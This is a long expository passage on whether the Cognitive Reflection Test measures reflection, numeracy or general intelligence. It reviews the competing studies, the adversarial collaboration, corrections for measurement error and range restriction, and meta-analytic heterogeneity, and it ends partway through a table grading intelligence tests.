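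They therefore computed two scores. The reflection score is the proportion of answers that aren't the lure, whether right or wrong. The calculation score is the proportion of those non-lure answers that are correct. If someone answers five puzzles and gives the lure twice, another wrong answer once and the right answer twice, their reflection score is 3 out of 5, or .60, and their calculation score is 2 out of 3, or .67.

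In their first study, 1,413 American adults answered five such puzzles online. On the bat-and-ball problem, 78 percent gave the lure, 14 percent answered correctly and 8 percent made some other mistake. More than a third of the people who avoided the lure still got the answer wrong. Frederick had treated the arithmetic as easy once people noticed the problem, but Sinayev and Peters cite a later study in which 58 percent of people got problems like the banana-and-bagel one wrong.

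The data did support separate abilities for avoiding the lure and finding the answer. A model with both abilities fitted much better than a model with a single ability, and the two correlated .40. Blacksmith, Behrend and Ruark (2019), in *Assessing the validity of inferences from scores on the cognitive reflection test*, used a similar two-step model but couldn't distinguish the intuitive and reflective factors. They concluded from further, exploratory analyses that CRT scores most likely reflect mental abilities. The two papers conflict on whether reflection can be separated from the rest of the test, but both sets of researchers doubt that reflection explains what the CRT predicts.

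Sinayev and Peters base that doubt on their second study, in which 1,478 members of an American survey panel took the three-item CRT, a numeracy test and four intelligence tests without numbers. The participants also made decisions, some of them for money, and answered questions about their finances, such as whether they had used a payday lender. Sinayev and Peters added the measures to a regression one at a time and recorded how much each improved the prediction of decision biases. After demographics and intelligence, reflection explained another 0.4 percent of the variance, calculation another 1 percent and numeracy another 2 percent. For financial outcomes, reflection added 0.2 percent, which could easily be due to chance, and numeracy added 1 percent.

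Reflection was entered into the regression before calculation and numeracy, so any explanatory power it shared with them was attributed to it, yet it added almost nothing. The order of entry therefore can't explain the result, but low reliability may explain part of it. In the first study, the reflection score had a reliability of only .54, compared with .67 for numeracy. The measure of decision biases had a reliability of only .37, and all the predictors together explained just 7 percent of its variance.

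The reflection and calculation scores also aren't as separate as their names suggest. Noticing that 10 cents is wrong takes some arithmetic, so people who are good with numbers will have higher reflection scores. People who type in nonsense will have high reflection scores too, because any answer other than the lure counts as reflection, though the results hardly changed when Sinayev and Peters removed the obvious cases. About 24 percent of the people in the second study gave the lure every time, so they had no other answers from which to work out a calculation score. Sinayev and Peters gave them zero, which counts a failure to reflect as a failure to calculate, but they report essentially identical results when they estimated the missing scores from numeracy, education, income and gender.

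In a reply, Gordon Pennycook and Robert Ross (2016) agreed that researchers had paid too little attention to numeracy but argued that Sinayev and Peters had looked for reflection in the wrong place. Doing well on the CRT takes both ability and the willingness to use it. When money is at stake, most people are willing to think, so differences in performance depend less on willingness and more on ability. Sinayev and Peters had suggested something similar about their own paid tasks.

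Pennycook and Ross reasoned that if the CRT were mainly a test of numeric ability, it shouldn't predict beliefs that have nothing to do with numbers. They reanalysed data that Pennycook and colleagues had published in 2014, using Sinayev and Peters's method of scoring the CRT. People with higher reflection scores were less religious, held less traditional moral values and judged disgusting but harmless acts less severely. The standardised coefficients were −.18, −.20 and −.23, after controlling for age, gender, education, income, calculation and numeracy. Neither calculation nor numeracy significantly predicted any of the three.

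This is a good answer to the claim that the CRT is a numeracy test, but not to the claim that it is an intelligence test. The re-analysis doesn't control for fluid or general intelligence, and avoiding lures is probably related to both. Pennycook and Ross cite a review of other studies, many of which did control for cognitive ability, and report that with few exceptions measures of analytic thinking, including the CRT, still predicted the outcomes. The strength of this evidence depends on how well those studies measured ability, because if an intelligence test is short or unreliable, the CRT may still predict outcomes partly by measuring intelligence that the test missed.

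## The view that the test also measures a tendency to reflect

Supporters of this view accept that the CRT requires ability, including reading and arithmetic, but argue that its lures set it apart. People usually have to do some work on a maths problem before they have an answer to write down, but someone who could solve the bat-and-ball problem and doesn't feel like checking can write the lure, 10 cents, and move on. Meyer and colleagues call the lures an "attractive off-ramp for those disinclined to stop and think". A CRT score would then depend on both whether people can do the maths and whether they check.

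The lures seem to work by leading people to do an easy sum instead of the one the question requires. According to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, one of Meyer and Frederick's experiments suggests that most people get to 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10.

A tendency to reflect could explain why CRT scores correlate with things that involve no arithmetic, such as religious belief or being impressed by meaningless sentences that sound profound. People who question their first answer to a puzzle may also question their first reaction to a claim. If so, the CRT should predict such things better than equally hard maths problems without tempting wrong answers.

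### The case against the lures

Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020) argued in *The false allure of fast lures* that the lures add nothing. They pointed out that the three original puzzles are typical school maths. The bat-and-ball problem has two unknowns, the widgets problem is about rates, and the lily pads problem is about exponential growth. Ordinary maths also takes some reflection. Someone looking for the next prime after 73 might think of 75 and 77, and would have to reject both before reaching 79.

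In Attali and Bar-Hillel's first study, 252 online workers attempted 24 problems. Six were CRT puzzles, and the other 18 came from a bank of questions for a graduate admissions test. Six of those 18 also had lures. The researchers found these six by looking for problems where students' wrong answers had come at least ten seconds faster than their right ones. One was to find the side of a square whose perimeter is 25. The lure is 5, and the answer is 6.25.

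The lures in the maths problems worked much like those in the CRT. Lures accounted for 57 percent of the errors on the CRT puzzles and 59 percent on the maths problems, excluding one problem of each type whose lure hardly anyone chose. On every problem, people who gave the lure answered faster than people who made another mistake.

A model with a single maths ability behind all 24 problems fitted the scores almost as well as a model with separate factors for the CRT and the maths. The two factors correlated .90, and by a common rule of thumb, factors that correlate above .85 are too alike to treat as different things. In the second study, of 1,286 people preparing for the admissions test, the correlation was .92.

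Attali and Bar-Hillel then checked how well the problems predicted performance on a set of reasoning and choice tasks. In the first study, the five CRT puzzles with working lures and the five best maths problems without lures each correlated .52 with the total score on these tasks. How well a problem predicted the score depended on how well it separated strong from weak solvers overall, not on how popular its lure was.

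The comparison slightly favoured the maths problems, because the five used were the best of twelve. In the second study, the CRT puzzles did slightly better (.54 against .48), but the difference could be due to chance. The choice of tasks matters more, because many were about probability, sample sizes and the like, where you'd expect people who are good at maths to do well anyway. If lures matter mainly for outcomes that have nothing to do with numbers, these tasks would not have shown it. Attali and Bar-Hillel raised this possibility and were already extending their work to outcomes outside reasoning. They also left open whether the problems were predictive because of maths ability, general intelligence or a reflective style.

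Familiarity may have affected the first study too. The online workers solved 62 percent of the CRT puzzles and the students only 52 percent, although the students did better on all 18 maths problems. The workers also took a median of 20 seconds per puzzle, compared with 50 for the students. Many workers had probably seen the puzzles before and remembered the answers. But familiarity can't fully explain the high correlation between the two factors, because it was equally high among the students.

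### The joint experiment

Attali and Bar-Hillel then worked with Frederick, Andrew Meyer and Daniel Kahneman, who had all treated the CRT as a measure of reflection. Kahneman, whose book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* helped make the bat-and-ball problem famous, had long promoted such adversarial collaborations, as he called them, in which researchers who disagree design and run a study together instead of criticising each other in print.

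Kahneman argues in *Adversarial Collaboration* that researchers tend to choose experiments they expect to support their own view, and that an opponent will push for experiments that might embarrass them. But he didn't expect many people to change their minds, because once they know a result they can usually find a way to fit it to their theory.

Meyer and colleagues recruited 4,407 people through four online platforms. Everyone began with an eight-item CRT, which included new versions of Frederick's puzzles. In one, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Two-thirds of people gave the lure, $30, as the price of the hammer, and 26 percent correctly said $15. The hardest item was about a basket of 60 red and green apples, with a third as many green apples as red. Only 14 percent correctly said that 15 were green, and 66 percent said 20.

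Participants then attempted eight problems from the quantitative section of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for graduate school applicants. These were about as hard as the CRT items but had no dominant lure. Putting the CRT first and by itself also addressed a concern from the 2020 paper that mixing the puzzles with ordinary maths might make people treat them as maths.

The researchers then measured four outcomes:

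- **Beliefs:** 17 items on evolution, religion, the paranormal and the profundity of meaningless sentences. People scored higher if they accepted evolution and rejected the rest.
- **Preferences:** nine choices, either between a small reward soon and a larger one later or between a sure amount and a gamble. People got a point each time they chose what high CRT scorers had chosen in earlier research.
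- **Non-mathematical reflection:** eight questions with lures that needed little or no maths.
- **Numeracy:** eight arithmetic questions, which always came last.

The collaborators agreed that reflection should matter more for some of these outcomes than others, but disagreed about whether the CRT would predict any of them differently from the maths test.

In the joint study, the two tests correlated .75, or .88 after correction for measurement error. This is close to what Attali and Bar-Hillel had found and still above their .85 cut-off. But a model with two factors fitted clearly better than a model with one. The error of approximation, which is lower when the correlations a model predicts are closer to those in the data, fell from .064 to .050 with the second factor. In the two earlier studies it had fallen by only .003 and .001.

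### What each test predicted

Meyer and colleagues used both tests together to predict each outcome. The coefficients in the table show how many standard deviations the outcome rises when one test score rises by one standard deviation while the other stays the same. The last two columns show how much of the variance in the outcome each test would explain by itself, calculated from the coefficients and the correlation of .75 between the tests. For beliefs, the CRT's correlation with the outcome is .29 + .75 × .17 = .42, so the CRT alone would explain 17 percent of the variance.

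| Outcome | CRT coefficient | Maths test coefficient | Variance explained by the CRT alone | Variance explained by the maths test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | .22 | .51 | 36% | 46% |
| Beliefs | .29 | .17 | 17% | 15% |
| Preferences | .23 | .09 | 9% | 7% |
| Non-mathematical reflection | .46 | .12 | 30% | 22% |

The CRT predicted numeracy worse than the maths test did and everything else better, as it should if it also measures a tendency to reflect. But the differences were small for beliefs and preferences. Meyer and colleagues report that the CRT explained 16 percent more of the variance in beliefs than the maths test, but this is a relative figure. The CRT explained about 17 percent of the variance and the maths test about 15 percent.

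The maths test had only eight questions, so the CRT might predict answers partly because it measures maths ability that the test missed. To check this, the researchers replaced the maths scores with an estimate of what an error-free maths test would show and left the CRT scores uncorrected, which put the CRT at a disadvantage. Its coefficients fell only slightly, to .24 for beliefs, .21 for preferences and .42 for non-mathematical reflection. The CRT still improved the prediction for 30 of the 34 questions in those three sets. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the CRT measures something besides maths.

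When they corrected both tests, the maths test added almost nothing except when predicting numeracy. For beliefs, the coefficients were .42 for the CRT and .04 for maths. This gap exaggerates the CRT's advantage, because the corrected tests overlap so much that a regression turns small differences in their correlations with beliefs into large differences in coefficients. The same figures imply that the corrected CRT correlates about .46 with beliefs and the corrected maths test about .41.

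The results for preferences are also hard to reconcile with some other research. *Does Cognitive Reflection Relate to Preferences and Socio-Economic Outcomes?* reports a pre-registered analysis of panel data in which people with higher reflection scores saved more and trusted others more, but weren't significantly more patient or more willing to take risks. In a much smaller sample, Glöckner and Jekel found no link between CRT scores and aversion to risk or loss. Meyer and colleagues' scoring might explain some of the difference, since they gave points for the choices that CRT scores had previously predicted.

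### Questions without maths

Even if the CRT predicts more than a maths test does, the extra predictive power might not come from reflection. To test this, Meyer and colleagues used the eight non-mathematical questions as a predictor. Scores on these questions correlated .88 with the CRT after correction. In a model that included both the maths test and these questions, the CRT added no predictive power. Maths scores were the only significant predictor of numeracy, and the non-mathematical questions were the only significant predictor of beliefs and preferences. So the CRT seems to predict beliefs because of what it shares with questions that have tempting wrong answers but no maths.

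The check used on the reasoning problems in the previous section can also test whether the CRT and the non-mathematical questions share more than maths ability. The published coefficients imply a corrected correlation of about .74 between the maths test and the non-mathematical questions. If those questions shared only maths ability with the CRT, the two would correlate about .88 × .74 = .65. They correlate .88, so they must share something else.

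The weak point is the correction for measurement error. The CRT's uncorrected correlation with the non-mathematical questions was about .55, again calculated from the coefficients. For the correction to raise this to .88, the eight questions would need a reliability of about .45, so more than half of the variation in people's scores on them would be random error. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest claims "rely heavily" on corrected scores. They assume that a longer set of questions would measure reflection separately from maths, which seems likely but can't be established from eight questions with so much random error.

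### A second chance

The other test of the reflection view doesn't depend on corrected scores. After the questions on beliefs, preferences and reflection, participants learned which CRT and maths problems they had got wrong, saw their original answers and could try again. The average CRT score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8.

Once people know that an answer is wrong, they no longer have to notice the error themselves, but they still have to do the maths. The new score should therefore measure maths ability better and reflection worse. If the CRT predicts other things because it measures maths ability, the new score should predict them better, since it is free of careless slips. If the CRT predicts them because it measures whether people check their answers, the new score should predict them worse.

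The table shows the coefficients when both scores predict each outcome together.

| Outcome | Original CRT score | CRT score after the second chance |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | .11 | .55 |
| Maths test | .33 | .47 |
| Beliefs | .21 | .23 |
| Preferences | .28 | .02 |
| Non-mathematical reflection | .48 | .08 |

The results for four of the five outcomes fit the reflection view. The new score predicted numeracy and maths better, while the original score predicted preferences and non-mathematical reflection much better. This is hard to explain if the CRT is only a maths test, because correcting careless mistakes should then have improved the prediction of every outcome.

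Beliefs are the exception, because the two scores predicted them about equally well overall. Meyer and colleagues say that this average hides differences among the individual belief items, but links with beliefs like religion are a large part of why people think the CRT measures more than maths. They conclude that the second chance weakened the link with outcomes other than maths and numeracy, but this holds only for preferences and non-mathematical reflection.

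Effort may also explain part of the large change for numeracy. The numeracy questions followed the second chance, near the end of a long questionnaire, so people who were still trying by then would have done better on both. That would fit with the smaller change for the maths test, which people had taken much earlier.

The second chance also shows that much of the difficulty isn't in noticing the mistake. On average, people got 5.3 of the 8 items wrong and corrected only 1.2 of them. Either the maths is harder than Frederick thought, or many people don't seriously try again. Meyer and Frederick's earlier work on people who stick with 10 cents suggests that some of the remaining errors come from stubbornness or lack of interest. If so, the new score still partly measures reluctance to think, and a cleaner procedure might have separated the two scores even more.

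All five researchers jointly concluded that the CRT isn't just a maths test, and they listed the argument of Attali and Bar-Hillel's 2020 paper among the claims that their results contradict. This is notable because Kahneman had said that people rarely change their minds.

### Reflection or a broader intelligence

Meyer and colleagues also cite the meta-analysis by Otero Moral and colleagues as an example of the view they oppose, that the CRT predicts things only because of its mathematical content. The meta-analysis makes a somewhat different claim, that the CRT measures general intelligence as well as numerical ability, and the joint study had no general intelligence test.

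Meyer and colleagues found that non-mathematical questions were the best predictor of beliefs, that a maths test was the best predictor of numeracy, and that the CRT added nothing to the two of them. They call the non-mathematical factor reflection, but acknowledge that they are assuming that questions without maths isolate it. General intelligence could produce the same results if the non-mathematical questions mostly measure general intelligence, the maths test measures general intelligence plus a lot of numerical ability, and the CRT is somewhere in between.

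A maths test can't stand in for a broad intelligence test here. Attali and Bar-Hillel cite research in which the quantitative and verbal sections of the GRE correlated .73 after correction, so they share only about 53 percent of their variance. People with strong verbal skills may be better at spotting the catch in a trick question and at recognising a meaningless sentence, regardless of how much they check their answers. The twin study that Dolan describes included a wider range of ability tests, but all its reflection questions involved maths, so it couldn't have found what Meyer and colleagues found.

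The joint study by Meyer and colleagues weakens the meta-analysis's conclusion that there is no sign of a separate reflection factor. They gave two tests with lures to the same people and found that the tests had something in common beyond maths, though it isn't clear what. The pooled analysis probably couldn't have detected a separate factor.

The joint study found a stronger link between the CRT and numerical ability than the meta-analysis did. Its corrected correlation of .88 means that the CRT and an ordinary maths test share 77 percent of their variance. That is more than the 69 percent that Otero Moral and colleagues attribute to intelligence and numerical ability together, and much more than the pooled correlations of .54 or .62 with numerical ability would suggest. One reason could be that everyone took both tests in the same online session, so people who weren't concentrating would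 have done badly on both.

The second-chance result is harder for the intelligence view to explain. If the CRT predicts performance on the non-mathematical questions because it measures general intelligence, removing careless mistakes shouldn't make it a worse predictor, but it did. Supporters could reply that noticing your own mistakes is part of being intelligent. Attali and Bar-Hillel quote a similar idea from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wrote in 1924 that intelligence "is an inhibitory process". On that definition, the two sides disagree more about terminology than about what the CRT measures.

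If reflection is a lasting trait, though, it should show up outside puzzles, and the evidence for that is weaker. Glöckner and Jekel expected people with high CRT scores to describe themselves as more diligent, prudent and perfectionist, but found no correlation with any of the three. They note that people's questionnaire answers often don't match their behaviour, so this doesn't count heavily against the reflection view. Byrd reports a more troublesome finding for the usual version of the CRT in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. Reflection tests that used maths correlated with people's moral decisions in the same way as a maths test did, while reflection tests that used logic did not. Even if reflection is a separate trait, a test that uses arithmetic may not distinguish it from skill with numbers.

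## How corrections for measurement error change the correlation

Both sides of this dispute rely on correlations corrected for measurement error, such as the pooled .53 between the CRT and general intelligence, and the .88 that Meyer and colleagues found between the CRT and a maths test. The uncorrected correlation between the CRT and the maths test was .75. Each correction adds more than .10, and the amount depends on the reliabilities researchers use.

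The correction turns around Spearman's formula for how error weakens a correlation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

### Why the formula works, and when it fails

Covariance measures how much two sets of scores rise and fall together. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. Random error doesn't change the covariance on average, because a lucky guess on one test is unrelated to scores on the other. But the error does spread the scores out, which makes the standard deviations too large and the correlation too small.

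A test with a variance of 10 and a reliability of .70 has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16. Without measurement error, its standard deviation would be √7, or 2.65, which is 3.16 × √.70. The error therefore reduces every correlation with this test to √.70, or 84 percent, of what it would be without the error. Error in the other test also reduces the correlation by the square root of that test's reliability, so dividing the observed correlation by both square roots corrects for the error in both tests.

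Correcting for measurement error assumes that the errors on the two tests are unrelated. When people take both tests in one sitting, lapses of concentration can affect both scores and raise the observed correlation, and the correction then magnifies the increase. In *Cognitive Reflection and General Mental Ability as Predictors of Job Performance*, Salgado, Otero and Moscoso (2019) argue that every published correlation between the CRT and another measure is too low. They are right that random error lowers correlations, but shared errors raise them.

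The reliabilities also have to be accurate, because the formula can give a result above 1. Meyer and colleagues' correction from .75 to .88 implies reliabilities of around .85. With reliabilities of .70, the formula would have given 1.07, which is impossible for a correlation.

The correction increases the margin of error along with the correlation, so it doesn't make a study more precise. Frederick's correlation of .43 between the CRT and the Wonderlic comes from 921 people, which gives it a margin of sampling error of about .05 either way. Dividing by about .76 to correct the correlation increases that margin to about .07, not counting uncertainty about the reliabilities themselves.

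### What happens to Frederick's .43

If the Wonderlic has a reliability of .85 and the CRT has a reliability of .65, the corrected correlation is .43 ÷ √(.85 × .65), or .58. With a CRT reliability of .58 it is .61, and with .76 it is about .535. All three CRT reliabilities come from studies in the job performance meta-analysis by Otero and colleagues. The table adds the average, lowest and highest reliabilities for the three-item test from their 2024 paper on sex differences, and shows how the corrected correlation changes if the Wonderlic is a little more or less reliable.

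| Reliability of the reflection test | Where it comes from | Corrected correlation if the Wonderlic's reliability is .80 | If it is .85 | If it is .90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .43 | Lowest of 46 figures for the three-item CRT | .73 | .71 | .69 |
| .58 | Three-item CRT, 475 people | .63 | .61 | .60 |
| .65 | Three-item CRT, 164 teachers | .60 | .58 | .56 |
| .68 | Average for the three-item CRT | .58 | .57 | .55 |
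| .76 | Seven-item test, the same teachers; 13-item test, the same 475 people | .55 | .53 | .52 |
| .80 | Highest figure for the three-item CRT | .54 | .52 | .51 |

The corrected correlation depends much less on the Wonderlic's reliability than on the CRT's. In the .85 column, the variance that the two tests share falls from 51 to 27 percent as the CRT's reliability rises, though the observed correlation is .43 throughout. The extreme reliabilities come from unusual samples. Those within one standard deviation of the average are more realistic and give corrected correlations between .53 and .60. Frederick's respondents took the three-item test, so a reliability of .76 is probably too high for them, and the corrected correlation is more likely .57.

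If a short and a long reflection test measure the same thing, their correlations with a third measure should agree once each has been corrected for its own test's reliability. In the sample of 475 people, the correlations with job performance were .30 and .34. Dividing them by the square roots of the reliabilities, .58 and .76, gives .39 for both. Among the teachers, the correction raised the correlations from .24 and .34 to .30 and .39, so they still differed. With 164 people, that difference could be chance, or the four extra puzzles in the long test may have measured something that the original three don't.

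### Borrowed reliabilities

Few studies report their own reliabilities, so Otero and colleagues correct the pooled correlation with the average of the reliabilities they can find, as if it held for all the studies. This list of reliabilities is called an *artifact distribution*. They also use its spread to help estimate how much of the variation between studies comes from differences in reliability.

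The lists of reliabilities can be short. The job performance analysis, for example, had them for only four of its seven samples. For grades and exam marks, the team took a list of seven reliabilities, averaging .87, from an earlier meta-analysis of student misconduct.

Borrowing reliabilities from other studies is reasonable if those studies resemble the ones that don't report them, and if the reliabilities belong to the tests that produced the correlations. The job performance analysis seems to fail the second condition. Its four reliabilities for reflection tests average .69, and they match the three-item test in three samples and a 13-item test in the fourth. But its average correlation of .28 comes from using the longer tests, whose reliabilities average .78 in the same four samples. Pairing .28 with .78 gives a corrected correlation of .34, and pairing the three-item average of .25 with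 .69 gives .32, compared with the published .36.

An error of this size wouldn't change anyone's mind about the CRT, but intelligence tests vary more in reliability than reflection tests of similar length. Among the students that Salgado and colleagues tested, the Wonderlic had reliabilities of .77 to .81, while a test of abstract puzzles by the psychologist Raymond Cattell had .67. The four matrix puzzles that Sobkow and colleagues used had .49. Suppose a study finds a correlation of .40 between Cattell's test and the three-item CRT. Correcting with the right reliabilities, .67 for Cattell's test and .68 for the CRT, raises the correlation to .59. If the researchers pooling the studies assume .90 for the intelligence test, perhaps because they used figures from the manuals of long commercial tests, the corrected correlation is .51.

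Selective reporting could also distort the average. A researcher whose test had a reliability of .43 has some reason to leave that figure out of the paper. If many researchers do this, the borrowed average is too high and the correction too small.

### Why three puzzles are hard to correct for

Most published reliabilities of the CRT are coefficients of *internal consistency*, which researchers calculate from how strongly the items correlate with one another. If a test has k items and their average correlation is r, the usual formula is

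reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three items with an average correlation of .41 have a reliability of .68, and six similar items would have .81. The formula for these figures treats anything that only one item measures as error. Someone who understands doubling will solve the lily pad problem both today and next month, and that understanding may well correlate with intelligence. But no other item in the test involves doubling, so the formula counts that understanding as error. This makes the reliability too low and the corrected correlation too high.

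Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. Each answer is scored right or wrong, and two items scored this way can't correlate perfectly unless equal numbers of people solve them. In the eight-item test that Meyer and colleagues used, 55 percent solved the easiest puzzle and 14 percent the hardest. Even if everyone who solved the hardest had also solved the easiest, the two would have correlated only .36. Salgado and colleagues add that scores on the three-item test are too lopsided for the usual calculation of internal consistency, and that ordinary correlations with it may not be trustworthy either.

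People who have seen the puzzles before tend to know all three answers, which makes the items correlate and raises the reliability coefficient. The correction formula then counts having seen the test as part of the trait. Testing people twice, a few weeks apart, would catch some kinds of error that internal consistency misses, such as having a bad day, but people remember these puzzles, so the second test would partly measure memory.

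Lengthening the test raises its reliability less than the formula predicts. In the sample of 475 people, the three original items had a reliability of .58. The formula predicts .86 for thirteen items of the same quality, but the actual 13-item test had .76. The ten new puzzles evidently don't correlate with one another as strongly as the first three do, so the reliability of a longer test is a poor guide to that of the short one.

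### Restriction of range

Samples of students, who are more alike in ability than the general public, give lower correlations even when both tests are perfectly reliable, so this restriction of range needs a separate correction. The usual formula requires one more number, u, which is the standard deviation of intelligence scores in the sample divided by the standard deviation in the population:

corrected correlation = (r ÷ u) ÷ √(1 + r² × (1 ÷ u² − 1))

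If the standard deviation of Wonderlic scores in Frederick's sample was 80 percent of the population's, correcting for the narrower range raises the correlation from .43 to .51. In the sample, Wonderlic scores account for .43², or 18.5 percent, of the variance in CRT scores. Their variance is 1.56 times as large in the population, because their standard deviation is 1.25 times as large. If we call the sample's CRT variance 100 units, the part that Wonderlic scores account for rises from 18.5 to 28.9 units, and the other 81.5 units stay the same. Wonderlic scores then account for 28.9 of 110.4 units, or 26 percent, and the correlation is the square root of that share, .51.

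The 80 percent is only an assumption. Frederick pooled students from MIT with students from much less selective universities, which must have restored some of the spread. The formula also requires the relationship to stay linear at lower ability levels, but a third of Frederick's mostly student sample already scored zero on the CRT. Less able people can't score lower, so adding them would raise the correlation by less than the formula predicts.

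The formula also assumes that universities chose their students by the intelligence test itself. They actually use grades and exams that are only related to it, which calls for a different and usually larger correction. Salgado and colleagues are unclear about this, describing the simpler correction in their methods and the more complicated one in their results.

Salgado and colleagues applied both corrections to data from the same people. They gave 705 students at the University of Santiago de Compostela a 13-item reflection test and either the Wonderlic or Cattell's test. The correlations in the four samples ranged from .33 to .55 and averaged .40. Correcting for reliability alone would raise that average to about .51. Correcting for restriction of range as well raised it to .56, with a 95 percent confidence interval of .48 to .64. The increase from .51 to .56 is what the simple formula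 would give if the students' scores had roughly nine-tenths of the population's spread.

The pooled .53 probably doesn't include a correction for restriction of range. The abstract of the 2022 paper by Otero Moral and colleagues doesn't mention one. In its 2021 paper, the team corrected only for sampling error and for measurement error in both variables, and in 2024 it listed the missing correction among the limitations of its work on sex differences. The .53 is also close to the .51 found for the Santiago students without this correction.

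If the pooled samples had less spread than the general public, the correlation for the public could be somewhat higher than .53. It would be about .57 if the samples had 90 percent of the public's spread, and about .62 if they had 80 percent. How far to raise the estimate depends on how many of the pooled samples were students, since samples of the general public need no such correction.

### Which figure to use

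An employer who gives applicants the CRT sees their actual scores, which include measurement error. The observed correlation between CRT and intelligence test scores, a little above .40, is therefore the relevant one for deciding whether the CRT could replace an intelligence test. Otero and colleagues recommend the intermediate figure of .31 for predicting job performance. They corrected it only for error in the performance measure, because employers care about how well people actually do the job. They keep the fully corrected .36 for questions of theory.

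The observed correlation is misleading when the question is whether reflection and intelligence are the same trait, because measurement error lowers it. Two equally good versions of a test with a reliability of .68 would correlate only .68 with each other, even though they measure exactly the same thing. The highest correlation to expect between that test and a Wonderlic with a reliability of .85 is .76. Frederick's correlation of .43 is 57 percent of this maximum, so the corrected correlation is .57.

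A corrected correlation of .56 doesn't necessarily mean that two tests measure separate traits. Salgado and colleagues take their .56 as a sign that reflection and general mental ability are "relatively independent constructs". But the correlation of .49 between the Wonderlic and the SAT in Frederick's data also becomes .56 if their reliabilities are .85 and .90, and hardly anyone thinks that the SAT measures a trait of its own.

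If the reliabilities are right, a corrected correlation below 1 means that the two tests differ in something besides random error. The difference could be reflection, arithmetic, or skill at word puzzles, or it could come from the intelligence test. The Wonderlic has a tight time limit and so rewards speed, while the Santiago students had unlimited time for the reflection test. A high value doesn't prove that the tests measure the same thing, since Meyer and colleagues found that two factors fitted their data better than one even at .88.

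## Whether unlike tests and samples can be averaged

Correcting a pooled correlation for measurement error makes sense if the studies all estimate roughly the same thing. The studies behind the .53 correlation between the CRT and general intelligence differ in who took part, which puzzles they solved and what counted as an intelligence test. If the true correlation is .35 in one kind of study and .70 in another, the average will be close to .53 but won't accurately describe either kind. Meta-analysts call such differences in the true correlation *heterogeneity*.

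The CRT's correlation with success in training, which mostly means grades and exam marks, can vary widely between samples. Otero and colleagues pooled 15 samples and got an average correlation of .27 before any correction, but it was .04 in one sample of 264 people and .61 in another of 269. Chance rarely moves a correlation in samples of this size by much more than .1 in either direction, so either the two groups differed or the researchers measured different things.

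### Two kinds of interval

A confidence interval gives the likely range of the average correlation. It gets narrower as researchers add samples, even if the correlations differ widely between samples. A credibility interval gives the range in which most of the true correlations lie. Adding samples doesn't narrow it, because its width depends on how much those correlations differ.

A credibility interval is based on the standard deviation of the true correlations, which researchers estimate by removing the variation that comes from chance and unreliable tests. About 80 percent of the true correlations should lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the average. For job performance, the average is .36 and the standard deviation is .106, so the interval runs from .22 to .50. Otero and colleagues report only the lower end and call it the 90 percent credibility value, because 90 percent of the true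 correlations should be above it.

| CRT correlated with | Samples | Corrected average | 95% confidence interval | 80% credibility interval | Variance explained by artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 7 | .36 | .26 to .46 | .22 to .50 | 38% |
| Success in training | 15 | .37 | .28 to .47 | .16 to .59 | 19% |

The training analysis has twice as many samples, and its confidence interval is slightly narrower. But its credibility interval is much wider, because the correlations with training differ more from study to study.

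The last column of the table is another measure of heterogeneity. *Artifacts* are things that make results differ even when the true correlation is the same everywhere, such as chance and differences in reliability. The variance to expect from chance alone is

(1 − r²)² ÷ (n − 1)

where r is the average observed correlation and n is the average sample size. For job performance, r is .28 and n is 215, which gives .0040. The observed correlations have a variance of .0119, so chance accounts for about a third of it. Differences in reliability bring the total to 38 percent. Otero and colleagues take the remaining 62 percent as a reason to look for *moderators*, which are features of the studies that change the correlation.

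Most of that 62 percent comes from a single sample, the 245 people in the study by Lado and colleagues, where a 13-item CRT correlated .05 with overall ratings of job performance. Without that sample, the average observed correlation rises from .28 to .33, and the other six correlations vary less than chance would predict. Several of those six studies measured performance with laboratory tasks, work samples or an assessment centre, so the type of performance measure may be the moderator, but one exception is not enough to tell.

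The percentage of variance that artifacts explain also depends on sample size. In their paper on sex differences, Otero and colleagues found that artifacts explained 33 percent of the variance for the three-item test and 60 percent for longer numerical tests. They suggested that moderators might affect the results for the three-item test but perhaps not for the longer ones. But the three-item samples averaged 672 people and the longer-test samples 371. Chance produces less variation in large samples, so the same amount of real variation makes up a larger share of the total. The estimated spread of the true values is a fairer comparison, and it differs less: .142 for the three-item test and .100 for the longer ones.

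The abstract of the intelligence paper by Otero Moral and colleagues reports no intervals, but they can be roughly estimated from the companion analyses. If the true correlations with intelligence vary as much as those with job performance, the 80 percent credibility interval around .53 runs from about .39 to .67. If they vary as much as those with training, it runs from about .31 to .75. The average would be much more certain, because it is based on 44 samples. Its confidence interval would be about .48 to .58 even with the larger variation. So even if .53 is a good estimate of the average, the next study could find a quite different correlation.

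### Longer tests

Welsh, Glöckner and Jekel, and Tolomeo and colleagues all found uncorrected correlations of .62 or .63, far above Frederick's .43 for the Wonderlic. Correlations from samples as large as Frederick's 921 people and the 486 Italians would almost never differ that much by chance.

All three recent studies used CRTs with six or seven items, but the higher reliability of longer tests can't account for the difference. If Frederick's test had a reliability of .68, raising it to .76 would raise the correlation from .43 to .45. Even if the reliability started at .58, the correlation would rise only to .49. The students in Santiago took a 13-item test, yet its correlations with intelligence tests averaged .40.

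The companion analyses also suggest that test length doesn't matter much after correction for reliability. The corrected correlation with job performance was .33 for the three-item test and .32 for other CRTs. For training, the correlations were .37 and .31. The groups being compared overlap, though. Of the 1,508 people in the job performance analysis, 884 took both kinds of test and are counted in both correlations.

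### The choice of intelligence test

Researchers have compared the CRT with long test batteries, vocabulary quizzes, matrix puzzles and college admission scores that people reported from memory. Welsh's data showed that the CRT is much more closely related to fluid intelligence than to crystallised intelligence, memory or speed. A study that uses a vocabulary quiz as its intelligence test will therefore probably find a lower correlation than one that uses reasoning problems, even if the participants are identical.

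One way to deal with this is to grade the intelligence tests. Callis, Gerrans and colleagues (2023) did so in *The association between intelligence and financial literacy*, a meta-analysis of people's knowledge of things like interest, inflation and insurance. They used guidelines that Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates drew up in 2017.

| Grade | Number of tests | Abilities covered | Testing time | Expected correlation with *g* |
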